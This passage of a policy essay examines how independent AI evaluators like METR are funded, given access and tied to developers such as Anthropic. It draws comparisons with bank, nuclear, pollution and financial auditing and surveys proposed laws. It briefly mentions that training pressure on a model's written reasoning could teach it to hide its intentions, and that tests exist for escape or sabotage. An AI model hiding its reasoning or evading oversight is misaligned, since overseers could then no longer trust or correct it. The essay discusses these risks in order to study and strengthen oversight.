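Under the October terms, METR has this right, and Anthropic can redact only information in specified categories. The November assessment had a broader redaction clause, perhaps because METR had started work in August, before Anthropic announced the new terms. METR's next report should show whether the narrower categories allow METR to publish more of the evidence.

Access had a clearer public benefit in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day. Anthropic had said in its public report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR had also read the private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible but thought the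 estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

The wording mattered because Anthropic had an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Testing through an API could not have revealed the difference between the two versions of the report.

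### Can a guest hold its host to account?

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026) that METR could not be a meaningful check. Gyges wrote that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke, and that METR's staff know Anthropic could remove them if they caused too much trouble. Gyges also objected to METR's social ties and its use of free tokens, and thought that METR, with about 35 employees, was far too small to keep track of a company with thousands.

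On this view, an ineffective check can do more harm than no check. If the public and lawmakers believe that METR works like a bank regulator, they may see less need for a real regulator. Gyges considers Amodei's comparison with bank supervision so misleading that it looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

Kalkar and colleagues' wider criticism is that outside evaluations usually depend on the developer's consent. This would be true even if METR were much larger and had no social ties to developers.

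Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her personal views, raised a different problem in September. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A financial auditor can give a short opinion because readers know roughly which rules the auditor applied. An AI evaluator has no such rules, so readers who get a verdict without the evidence have to trust the evaluator's judgement. Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards on that basis. METR's own assessment ran into this problem six weeks later, with most of its best evidence missing.

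Anthropic's case for embedded evaluators starts with its decision not to publish everything. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Letting a trusted evaluator see this information and report a conclusion is better than letting no outsider see it. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report. He also supported a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which could give lawmakers the missing evidence without giving it to competitors.

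Anthropic also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. An embedded team can hardly avoid all operational dependence, since it works in the company's offices, on its laptops and with its tools. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that access must come with expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An outside team can't repeat the November assessment without Anthropic's data.

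METR responds to doubts about its independence by disclosing the limits on its work. It reserves the right to tell readers whether a company redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted information. Without this right, readers of the November assessment could not have known that the published evidence was the weaker part of the case.

METR has also criticised Anthropic in public, which is evidence against the charge that it is too dependent to do so. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Part of Anthropic's case rested on a staff survey that had too few respondents and overly coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR published its original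 review beside a version updated for Anthropic's planned corrections, and recommended that readers use the original.

These criticisms show that METR can embarrass Anthropic and still get more access, since Anthropic brought in METR's embedded team months after the May review. They don't show how often METR softened its wording or left out a problem. In both reviews, METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low. METR and Anthropic have not yet faced a harder case, in which METR concludes that a model is too dangerous to use but Anthropic wants to keep using it.

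Gyges's objection about staff numbers also has some merit. Two and a half people can check a company's most important claims by sampling its records, as auditors do, but they depend on the company to show them where the relevant records are. They are more likely to find a mistake in a document they receive than to notice that a relevant document is missing.

### Inspectors who don't need an invitation

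Amodei and Anthropic both compare embedded evaluators with the examiners that regulators station at large banks. The working arrangements are similar, but a bank can't withdraw its examiners' access. Under US federal law, examiners of national banks can investigate all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. If they find serious problems, their agency can order the bank to change its practices or remove the people responsible.

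Nuclear power is an even closer comparison. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at plants. Its regulations have long required plant owners to give them office space and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to the usual rules on security, radiation and safety. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. By contrast, OpenAI's assessors need OpenAI's approval before they speak freely to many of its employees. The NRC also limits how long an inspector may stay at one plant, so that familiarity doesn't make inspectors less critical. It can order an unsafe reactor to shut down.

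| | Bank examiners | Nuclear resident inspectors | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of access | Federal law | Federal law and NRC rules | The company's commitment |
| Can the company end it? | No | No | Nothing in law prevents it |
| Can the inspector's organisation order changes? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the public see the findings? | Rarely, because examination reports are confidential | Usually, except for security matters | Yes, with redactions |

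A legal right of access doesn't guarantee that findings will be published. Bank examiners can demand far more than METR can, but the public learns less from their routine reports than from METR's. An AI inspector with a bank examiner's powers and confidentiality rules could have seen both versions of Anthropic's August report but would not have been free to tell anyone how they differed. Nuclear inspection combines a legal right of entry with public reports.

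Inspectors with secure access can still fail to stop serious problems, as OCC examiners did at JPMorgan before the London Whale losses. The NRC had resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio while leaking boric acid ate through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Workers found the hole during repairs in 2002, when only a thin steel lining held back the reactor's high-pressure cooling water.

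## Payment, free computing and personal ties

A company that is legally required to admit inspectors may still be able to influence their salaries and careers. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that outside evaluators who depend on steady demand from AI companies have an incentive to produce favourable assessments. Suppose a firm earns $500,000 a year from a developer, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing next year's contract from 10% to 40%. The report would cost the firm $150,000 on average, even if the developer never offered a bribe or mentioned the contract.

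A developer can also shop for a lenient evaluator. Suppose it asks three honest firms to test a dangerous model, and each has an independent 10% chance of missing the danger. If the developer can choose which report to publish, it has a 27% chance of getting at least one clean report. Once evaluators know that clients shop around, a reputation for leniency brings them more business.

The fear of losing access can have a similar effect on an unpaid evaluator. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it wrote in May 2026 that its need for strong working relationships with them had affected its Frontier Risk Report. It let companies withdraw silently before they approved the release of any non-public information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company withdrew. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also left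 out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the risk. METR made some of these choices partly to protect its relationships, and all of them suited the companies, though an evaluator with no ties might also have dropped a claim it couldn't defend. METR stands by its conclusions.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much these pressures matter comes from a two-year experiment at factories in Gujarat, in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran it with the state's pollution regulator and report it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

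Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had been required to hire an outside auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plants chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the results. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), although the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the experiment, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

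The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants in two industrial regions to a new system.

| | Old system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant hired one | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Repeat measurements | None announced | Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of readings without warning the plant |
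| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees according to accuracy |

The pool held money the researchers had raised for the study, so the experiment did not test a levy on the plants. Near the end, the colleges also took repeat measurements at plants in the old system, which let the researchers compare the auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

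Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. Auditors reported 73% of their readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, while only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. The researchers concluded that auditors had made up numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

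Across all the pollutants, 56% of repeat readings at these plants met the limits, but auditors reported compliance about 29 percentage points more often. The new system cut that gap by 23 points, or roughly 80%. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported fewer compliant readings at plants under the new rules, so the change did not come just from more honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

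The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very high readings at plants in the old system, and it falls to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped.

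The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. The new system combined random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat measurements, and its auditors earned nearly twice the usual fee. The researchers had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. For example, central payment might achieve little if plants could still choose lenient auditors, and a plant could secretly pay an assigned auditor if nobody checked the auditor's work.

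Weaker evidence suggests that checking and rewards each had a separate effect. When auditors began to be paid for accuracy in the second year, reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. Audit firms also became more accurate at plants in the old system, which still paid them, soon after the colleges remeasured pollution at one of the firms' clients. Duflo and colleagues treat this last result as tentative, but it suggests that an evaluator paid by a client may behave better if someone else might repeat the work.

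AI evaluators would find that remedy harder to apply. An engineer can return to a chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutant, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would sabotage its developer. Inventing readings is also a cruder offence than wording a finding gently, so the 80% reduction can't be used to predict what new payment rules would achieve in AI.

Auditors in Gujarat's old system reported violations in about 17% of their readings and were still badly biased. Willingness to report some bad news is therefore not enough to show that an evaluator is unbiased, and this applies to METR's public criticism of Anthropic in May. Measuring bias would require knowing what an evaluator with no such ties would have found in the same cases.

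### Who pays for a credit rating

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they earned most of their income from issuers, the organisations selling the bonds. An issuer could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and pay only for the rating it decided to use, which made it easy to shop for a favourable rating. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the agencies that required issuers to pay upfront.

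An older change in the credit rating industry isolates the effect of payment better than the Gujarat experiment does. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged bond issuers while S&P still charged investors, but in 1974 S&P switched to charging issuers too. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after the switch. S&P's ratings had been lower than Moody's, but after the switch they rose until the two no longer differed. The increase came only in bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit quality, where an agency had the most to gain from rating generously.

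S&P's business model was not randomly assigned, so something else that changed in 1974 may have raised its ratings. The comparison also can't show whether S&P had been too harsh before or became too lenient afterwards. But a general change in S&P's methods would not easily explain why its ratings rose only where the conflict of interest was strongest.

Duflo and colleagues cite two later studies with similar findings. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found a larger gap between their ratings when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debts sold in slices. The team that monitored existing ratings judged more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the difference between their judgements predicted later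 downgrades.

The prospect of a job can affect ratings too. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia studied analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. Before moving, these analysts inflated their future employers' ratings relative to other agencies' ratings, but did not do this for the other companies they covered. A rule about the agency's fees would not have prevented this, since the benefit went to the analyst.

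### How AI evaluators pay their bills

METR relies mainly on donations and has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its supporters include foundations, UK AISI and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR was once open to donations from individual employees of AI developers, with restrictions such as excluding senior decision-makers. It now refuses any donation made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

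METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers. Developers charge customers by the token, so this amounts to free computing. METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so losing them would affect much of its work, but it could buy tokens for released models like any other customer. Developers have more leverage over METR through access to unreleased models and interviews with the engineers who trained them, because no customer can buy either.

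Epoch AI takes donations and does paid work. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more, which total about $50 million since 2022. About 96% of this came from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Epoch has also done model evaluations with Google DeepMind and xAI, and a small benchmark project with Anthropic. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, to avoid accidentally subsidising its partners. Before taking on a project, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes.

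OpenAI commissioned much of FrontierMath, and Epoch lists two more FrontierMath projects with the company in 2026, including an audit of the benchmark's data. Both came after Epoch published a score for o3 far below OpenAI's headline figure, so that embarrassing result did not end the relationship. One case can't show whether the hope of more work ever made Epoch more cautious.

Apollo Research thinks developers should pay for evaluations. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it asks for a fair market price and refuses any fee that depends on the outcome. It also refuses other grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. In January 2026, Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission.

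Apollo's ban on outcome-based fees rules out the most direct way to buy a result. But an evaluator may still hope for a second contract, which can depend on the first report even if the fee for that report was fixed. Charging the developer has some merit, because free evaluations leave donors paying for checks on some of the world's richest companies. Thurnherr and colleagues say AI companies should arguably bear most of the cost, since they gain the most from advanced models, but they would keep the question of who pays separate from who does the work.

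Large commercial firms can have other business with the developers they evaluate. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has partnered with Accenture to create a full-service evaluation practice, and they list the partnership among evaluations that developers commission and pay for. Accenture also helps its clients adopt Anthropic's models, and in December 2025 the two companies announced plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture is big enough to survive losing any evaluation contract, but a harsh report could endanger consulting work worth much more than the fee.

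Government institutes such as UK AISI have public budgets, so they don't need fees from developers. Thurnherr and colleagues see government-led test development as more independent and better suited to classified information, but costly. The nonprofits METR and Epoch also receive public money through contracts with the European AI Office, and they have built a software engineering benchmark together. These evaluators are separate organisations, but they share some funders and some work.

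The benefits that evaluators receive differ in how easily an evaluator could do without them.

| Benefit | Example | Could the evaluator replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Apollo's fees from developers | Yes, if donors or governments will pay |
| Free computing | METR's free tokens | Yes for released models, at the public price |
| Access | METR's work inside Anthropic | No, unless the law requires access |
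| Equity | Epoch's shares in AI and chip companies | It could sell them and buy something else |
| Donors' holdings | Early Anthropic investors who fund evaluators | Only by finding other donors |

Epoch discloses that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio. It reasons that these stocks would give it more money if AI advances quickly, when its work would matter most. They probably create only a weak direct incentive to avoid reports that would lower their price. If an evaluator owned $2 million of such stocks and one of its reports lowered their price by 1%, it would lose $20,000. That is less than the $30,000 threshold under which Epoch may leave a project off its public list. Owning shares in a single developer would be more serious, especially if a bad safety finding could delay a major release.

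Some donors have invested in companies that their grantees evaluate. In 2021, Anthropic announced its first major funding round, led by Jaan Tallinn, with Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the other investors. Tallinn gave Epoch $600,000 in January 2025. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main source of Coefficient Giving's money, and Schmidt Sciences has supported both METR and Epoch. The 2021 investments don't show what the donors own today, and there is no evidence that any of them asked an evaluator to change a finding. An evaluator could still reduce doubts about its independence by asking its large donors to disclose their current holdings.

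### Colleagues, friends and future employers

People often move between developers and evaluators. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, and Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became UK AISI's chief scientist. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and later joined Anthropic. He has publicly disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving made most of its donations to Epoch after he left Coefficient Giving.

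METR's disclosures show how working relationships can make it hard to separate helping with a document from judging it. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR says that a few of its staff gave informal feedback on early drafts of the report before the official review began. METR then sent Anthropic its criticisms, and Anthropic revised the report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The published version listed 12, including three significant ones.

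This process improved the report and uncovered at least one important mistake. Anthropic had first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. A distant reviewer with only the finished report might never have raised the question.

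But the process also meant that METR was judging a document its staff had helped shape. IEEE's rule against checking software one helped build makes just as much sense for a safety report. METR tried to get beyond Anthropic's official account by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's written answers, but it had interviewed only one by the time of publication.

Working in the same building, as METR's embedded team does at Anthropic, may strengthen personal ties. Some psychologists argue that auditors who are deeply involved with a client can't remain impartial even if they try. The Gujarat results suggest that better incentives can overcome at least some ties, but those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant.

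METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose any that remain in its assessments of companies. Apollo goes further by removing anyone who has a financial interest in a company from the evaluation of that company. This rule covers a former employee who still owns shares, but not one who has close friends at the company but no shares. Friendship is hard to define in a policy, and divestment can't remove it.

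### The case for tolerating some ties

An evaluator that hired nobody with connections to AI companies would have few experts to choose from. Much of the expertise needed to design evaluations is in the private sector, as Thurnherr and colleagues note. METR has said that it must hire people who might otherwise work for the leading developers, and it offers base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page. Good pay makes a move to a developer less tempting, but it also makes METR more dependent on its donors.

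Excluding every evaluator with ties to developers could make evaluations worse. Suppose an evaluator who has worked at a developer finds 90% of a model's serious faults, while one from an unrelated field finds 60% and reports them all. If loyalty leads the first evaluator to hold back a fifth of what she finds, she still reports 72% of the faults. The outsider would report more only if the first evaluator held back more than a third of her findings. Nobody has measured these rates for AI evaluators.

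Evaluators funded by governments instead of developers face other pressures. Governments want AI companies to invest in their countries. In July 2025, the UK government signed an agreement with OpenAI that covered both possible investment in data centres and closer information-sharing with UK AISI. Ministers can also change what a public institute works on. When the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

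Philanthropists may push evaluators in the opposite direction from developers. A donor who fears that AI could cause a catastrophe may be more impressed by alarming results, and METR's mission statement warns that humanity could lose control of AI. Still, METR agreed with Anthropic in October 2025 that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from the models under review was low, so any such pressure doesn't always produce alarming results. Relying on one donor could also leave an evaluator more dependent on developers. If Coefficient Giving withdrew, Epoch would probably have to shrink or do more paid work, some of it perhaps for the companies whose models it tests.

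These pressures don't all favour the same answer. An evaluator paid by developers has a financial reason to conclude that a model is safe, while one funded by worried donors has a financial reason to conclude that it is dangerous. If the two agree, their agreement is harder to explain by money than agreement between two firms paid by the same developer, although both could still have made the same error because they used the same test software.

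## What structural separation requires and what it costs

Changing who pays an evaluator does not stop it from sharing software with the developer, so each channel of dependence needs its own safeguard. The table lists access and publication in separate rows because an evaluator can have one without the other.

| Channel | Minimum safeguard | Stronger safeguard | Kind of evidence | Who has adopted some of it |
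|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Disclosure of who wrote, paid for and saw them | Questions the developer has never seen, with a limit on tries | Measurements of leaked questions; calculations for repeated tries | Epoch AI discloses OpenAI's access to FrontierMath; ARC Prize keeps some games private |
| Test software | Known-answer checks and complete logs | A second harness from another source for a sample of tasks | Measured gaps between harnesses; experiments with separately written programs | ARC Prize publishes scores from two harnesses |
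| Access | Written terms before work starts, and a public list of refusals | A legal right of access | Experiments with hidden abilities; the record of bank and nuclear inspectors | Transluce has promised to list refusals; bank and nuclear inspectors have the legal right |
| Publication | No veto, and redactions only in named categories | The full report also goes to an authority that can act on it | Comparison of journal articles with FDA files on the same trials | Anthropic, in its October terms with METR; drug companies, which must send the FDA their unpublished trials |
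| Money | A fee that doesn't depend on the result, and no other business with the developer | Another body chooses and pays the evaluator | A randomised experiment in Gujarat; ratings before and after S&P changed who paid | Apollo refuses outcome-based fees; METR takes no payment |
| Personal ties | Disclosure of recent jobs and job talks; no evaluators who own shares in the developer | Waiting periods before changing sides, and rotation | A study of analysts who joined companies they had rated | Apollo removes staff with a financial interest; the NRC limits inspectors' stays |

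The best-designed study supports the financial safeguards, but it examined pollution audits. The evidence on test harnesses comes from AI and shows that they change scores, but not that using a second harness leads to safer decisions.

### AEF-1

Evaluators have turned some of the minimum safeguards into a standard called AEF-1, which Stosz and colleagues wrote for the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI systems. The forum published it in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce, itself an evaluator, founded and chairs the forum, so evaluators helped write the standard that readers will use to judge them.

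An evaluator fills in an AEF-1 checklist for each evaluation. In Adan and colleagues' summary, the evaluator must at least be able to send the model open-ended queries, and ideally can also examine its internal workings. The evaluator also needs enough computing power to repeat and extend its tests, enough time to do them thoroughly, and control over their scope, methods and presentation.

The standard also requires that the developer not have had "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator, and that the evaluator disclose potential conflicts of interest. Staff should stay out of an evaluation if they or their immediate family directly own shares in the company.

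*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that these rules have gaps. The checklist question covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors, not people who have just left or hope to join. One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, and METR could still correctly answer "No". Readers could learn of the talks from METR's own disclosures, which Bak-Coleman cites, but not from that answer. Scientific journals also consider earlier interests. PNAS, for example, counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

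AEF-1 bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but doesn't expressly bar the developer's rivals from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still owns the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not stop the assessment. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. US heart associations face similar conflicts when they write medical guidelines. They let an expert with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

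Like Adan and colleagues' definition of independence, the standard protects against pressure from the developer more than against shared error. An evaluator with full control over its methods may still choose the developer's harness, and its results would then be affected by any errors in that harness.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets stricter terms for teams that work inside a developer. Their organisations should have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies. Accenture, which helps its clients adopt Claude, would have trouble meeting that condition at Anthropic. The letter also asks each company to admit several evaluation organisations and let them say where their conclusions differ. This could reduce shared error if the organisations use different methods.

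### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much confidence a report deserves, which a completed checklist doesn't do. At AAL-1, which it calls the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At AAL-3, they take still less for granted, and at AAL-4 they can rule out materially significant deception by the company.

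In the break-in example, an AAL-1 auditor would test the model the company supplied and accept the company's claim that customers will get the same one. An AAL-2 auditor might check that claim against internal records and interviews. An AAL-4 auditor would have to be able to detect a company that had swapped the model and forged the records.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and considers AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. METR's autumn work at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, including interviews and internal models' scores. But an assurance level describes what the auditor could establish, and redactions in METR's assessment kept much of the evidence from readers.

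The proposal also says that auditors should set their own measures and criteria "rather than simply validating companies' preselected approaches". It calls for standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and for a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies in either direction. Findings should lapse when a key assumption behind them no longer holds, for example because the company has changed the model. Governments should support a non-profit body to check the auditors, like the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States.

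### The rules for financial auditors after 2002

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned millions in consulting fees from Enron (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which changed how auditors of public companies work.

The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which can discipline audit firms. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Public companies and brokers fund it through compulsory fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget.

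An audit firm may no longer sell a company it audits certain other services, such as bookkeeping, financial software design or asset valuation. These bans reduce the income the firm could lose by upsetting the client, and they stop it from auditing its own work. By the same logic, Kalkar and colleagues argue that AI evaluators should not sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate.

The partners who lead and review an audit must hand over to others after five years, but the audit firm can stay for decades. Britain also requires listed companies to change firms at least every 20 years. Koivula and Tlaie want AI assessors to rotate in a similar way. In a young field, rotating people is easier than rotating organisations because it takes only two qualified people in the same organisation.

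US law makes members of an audit team wait a year before taking certain senior financial jobs at the client. A similar rule for AI evaluators would cover some of the job moves that AEF-1's checklist leaves out.

These reforms left the audited company paying its auditor, although independent directors, rather than managers, now choose the firm. About 46% of the audits the PCAOB inspected in 2023 still had at least one area in which the auditor lacked enough evidence to support its opinion. The PCAOB picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower.

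Unlike AI evaluators, financial auditors also have rules about how they obtain data. To check a company's cash, an auditor normally asks the bank directly and keeps control of the request, so that the client can't alter the reply. An AI evaluator usually gets its records from the developer. A cloud company's usage records could provide an outside check on some of the developer's claims, such as how much computing a training run used.

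### A pooled fund, step by step

Kalkar and colleagues propose a system in which AI companies pay for evaluations but another body selects and pays the evaluators. They call these evaluators independent verification organisations, or IVOs.

A law would require companies to pay into a fund in advance. Each company's fees would depend on the expected work, including how often it changes its models and how complex the assessments are. A public authority would approve the fees and the fund's budget.

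A designation body would decide which organisations qualify as IVOs and for what work. An organisation qualified to evaluate classroom tutoring software would not automatically qualify to test hacking abilities. A separately governed fund administrator would invite bids for each evaluation. Each bidder would submit a plan covering the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence it needs. A committee would reject bidders without the necessary skills or security and compare prices only among the rest. The company could object to a bidder with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but could not choose the winner.

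If the company refused to share some information, it would have to suggest an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision. An IVO that still lacked essential information could report that it had too little evidence for a verdict, so a company couldn't get a pass by withholding records.

The administrator would pay in stages, for example when the IVO delivers its evidence. The IVO would earn no more for a favourable result or for finding more faults. The company could dispute the findings before a second panel of evaluators. A protected reserve would pay for this panel and for replications, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto either.

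Like the new audit system in Gujarat, this design combines outside selection, central payment and repeat checks. An IVO's finding would not by itself force a change, unlike the effective challenge that bank regulators ask for. Kalkar and colleagues treat findings as evidence for regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to act on.

Koivula and Tlaie had proposed a simpler version in 2025, a fund that the companies would set up themselves. Each would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for the largest companies. If five companies each spent $60 billion, the fund would receive $150 million, about twice what METR raised in commitments in its recent fundraising (about $71 million), so it could pay for a good deal of work. But a company could leave a voluntary fund after a harsh report. Kalkar and colleagues see the same weakness in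 Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals over the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta can't take back the money it has put into the board's trust, but the board needs Meta to keep adding more.

The Health Effects Institute in Boston is a more encouraging precedent. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the vehicle industry fund it jointly, and one committee oversees its research while another reviews the results. In 2000, researchers working for the institute reanalysed the data behind two major studies that had linked air pollution to early deaths. They largely confirmed the findings, which supported stricter pollution rules that many companies opposed. This shows that research funded partly by industry can produce results the industry dislikes, but a single case can't show how often that happens.

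With a pooled fund, the companies as a group would still supply the money, so they might press for tight deadlines, as drug companies can when they negotiate review goals with the FDA. Most of the bodies in the plan don't yet exist. The full report on each evaluation would go to the company, the designation body and, where needed, a regulator or court. The public would see only a short statement about each evaluation and combined findings from many of them, so it could learn less about a single model than it does now from METR's reports.

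The fund could also create new shared errors. One of its five accounts would pay for reusable test methods that every IVO could use. If most IVOs adopted the same faulty method, they would make the same errors despite being independent of the developers. The administrator could reduce this risk by requiring replications to use different methods.

### What the law requires

US lawmakers have moved faster on deciding who may evaluate AI than on how to separate the evaluators' tools.

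| Measure | Status | Must developers undergo evaluation? | Who approves the evaluators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yes, large frontier developers every year from 2028 | No approving body specified |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | No | The state's Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | No, but AI auditors must register by 2029 | The same agency keeps the register |
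| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | No, it sets up a voluntary pilot | The Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five IVOs |
| EU Code of Practice | In use, but companies choose whether to sign | Yes for signatories, with exceptions | No approving body |
| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | Yes, very large frontier developers twice a year | The Department of Commerce |

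Illinois has the strongest state requirement. Each large frontier developer must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" (quoted in Charnock and colleagues). Auditors must be competent and "financially independent" of frontier companies. Since the developer hires the auditor, this presumably bars auditors from owning shares in these companies or doing other business with them, but not from accepting the audit fee. The audit covers compliance with the law, which requires developers to publish a safety framework. A developer could therefore pass by following its procedures, even if a test in those procedures was faulty.

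Under California's SB 813, an organisation that wants official status as an independent verification organisation (IVO) must show "expertise, independence, and documented methods". The requirement for documented methods could let the state ask where an evaluator's test software comes from. But the bill doesn't require any company to hire an IVO, so a developer with a worrying model can choose not to.

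In Connecticut, companies that pass verification can use it as supporting evidence in civil cases, which gives them a reason to take part. A favourable report would then be worth money, so it matters more that companies can't shop among the five approved organisations.

Under the FRONTIER AI Act, licensed IVOs would check whether developers are reducing catastrophic risks. The act would also task the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation with developing evaluation frameworks and standards. This could give developers less say over evaluation methods, but if every IVO used one official framework, they could all repeat its mistakes.

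Kalkar and colleagues compare all these American measures and list no rule on who must supply the test software or keep the questions secret. The agencies in charge could still add such rules when they decide what independence means in practice.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test models that pose systemic risks. A company can skip this step if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if an early search finds no qualified evaluator. The code suggests that 20 business days may be enough for most evaluations. For checks after release, signatories must give some outside evaluators free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not train on the evaluators' questions without permission or retaliate against evaluators for publishing,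 as long as the evaluators meet certain conditions.

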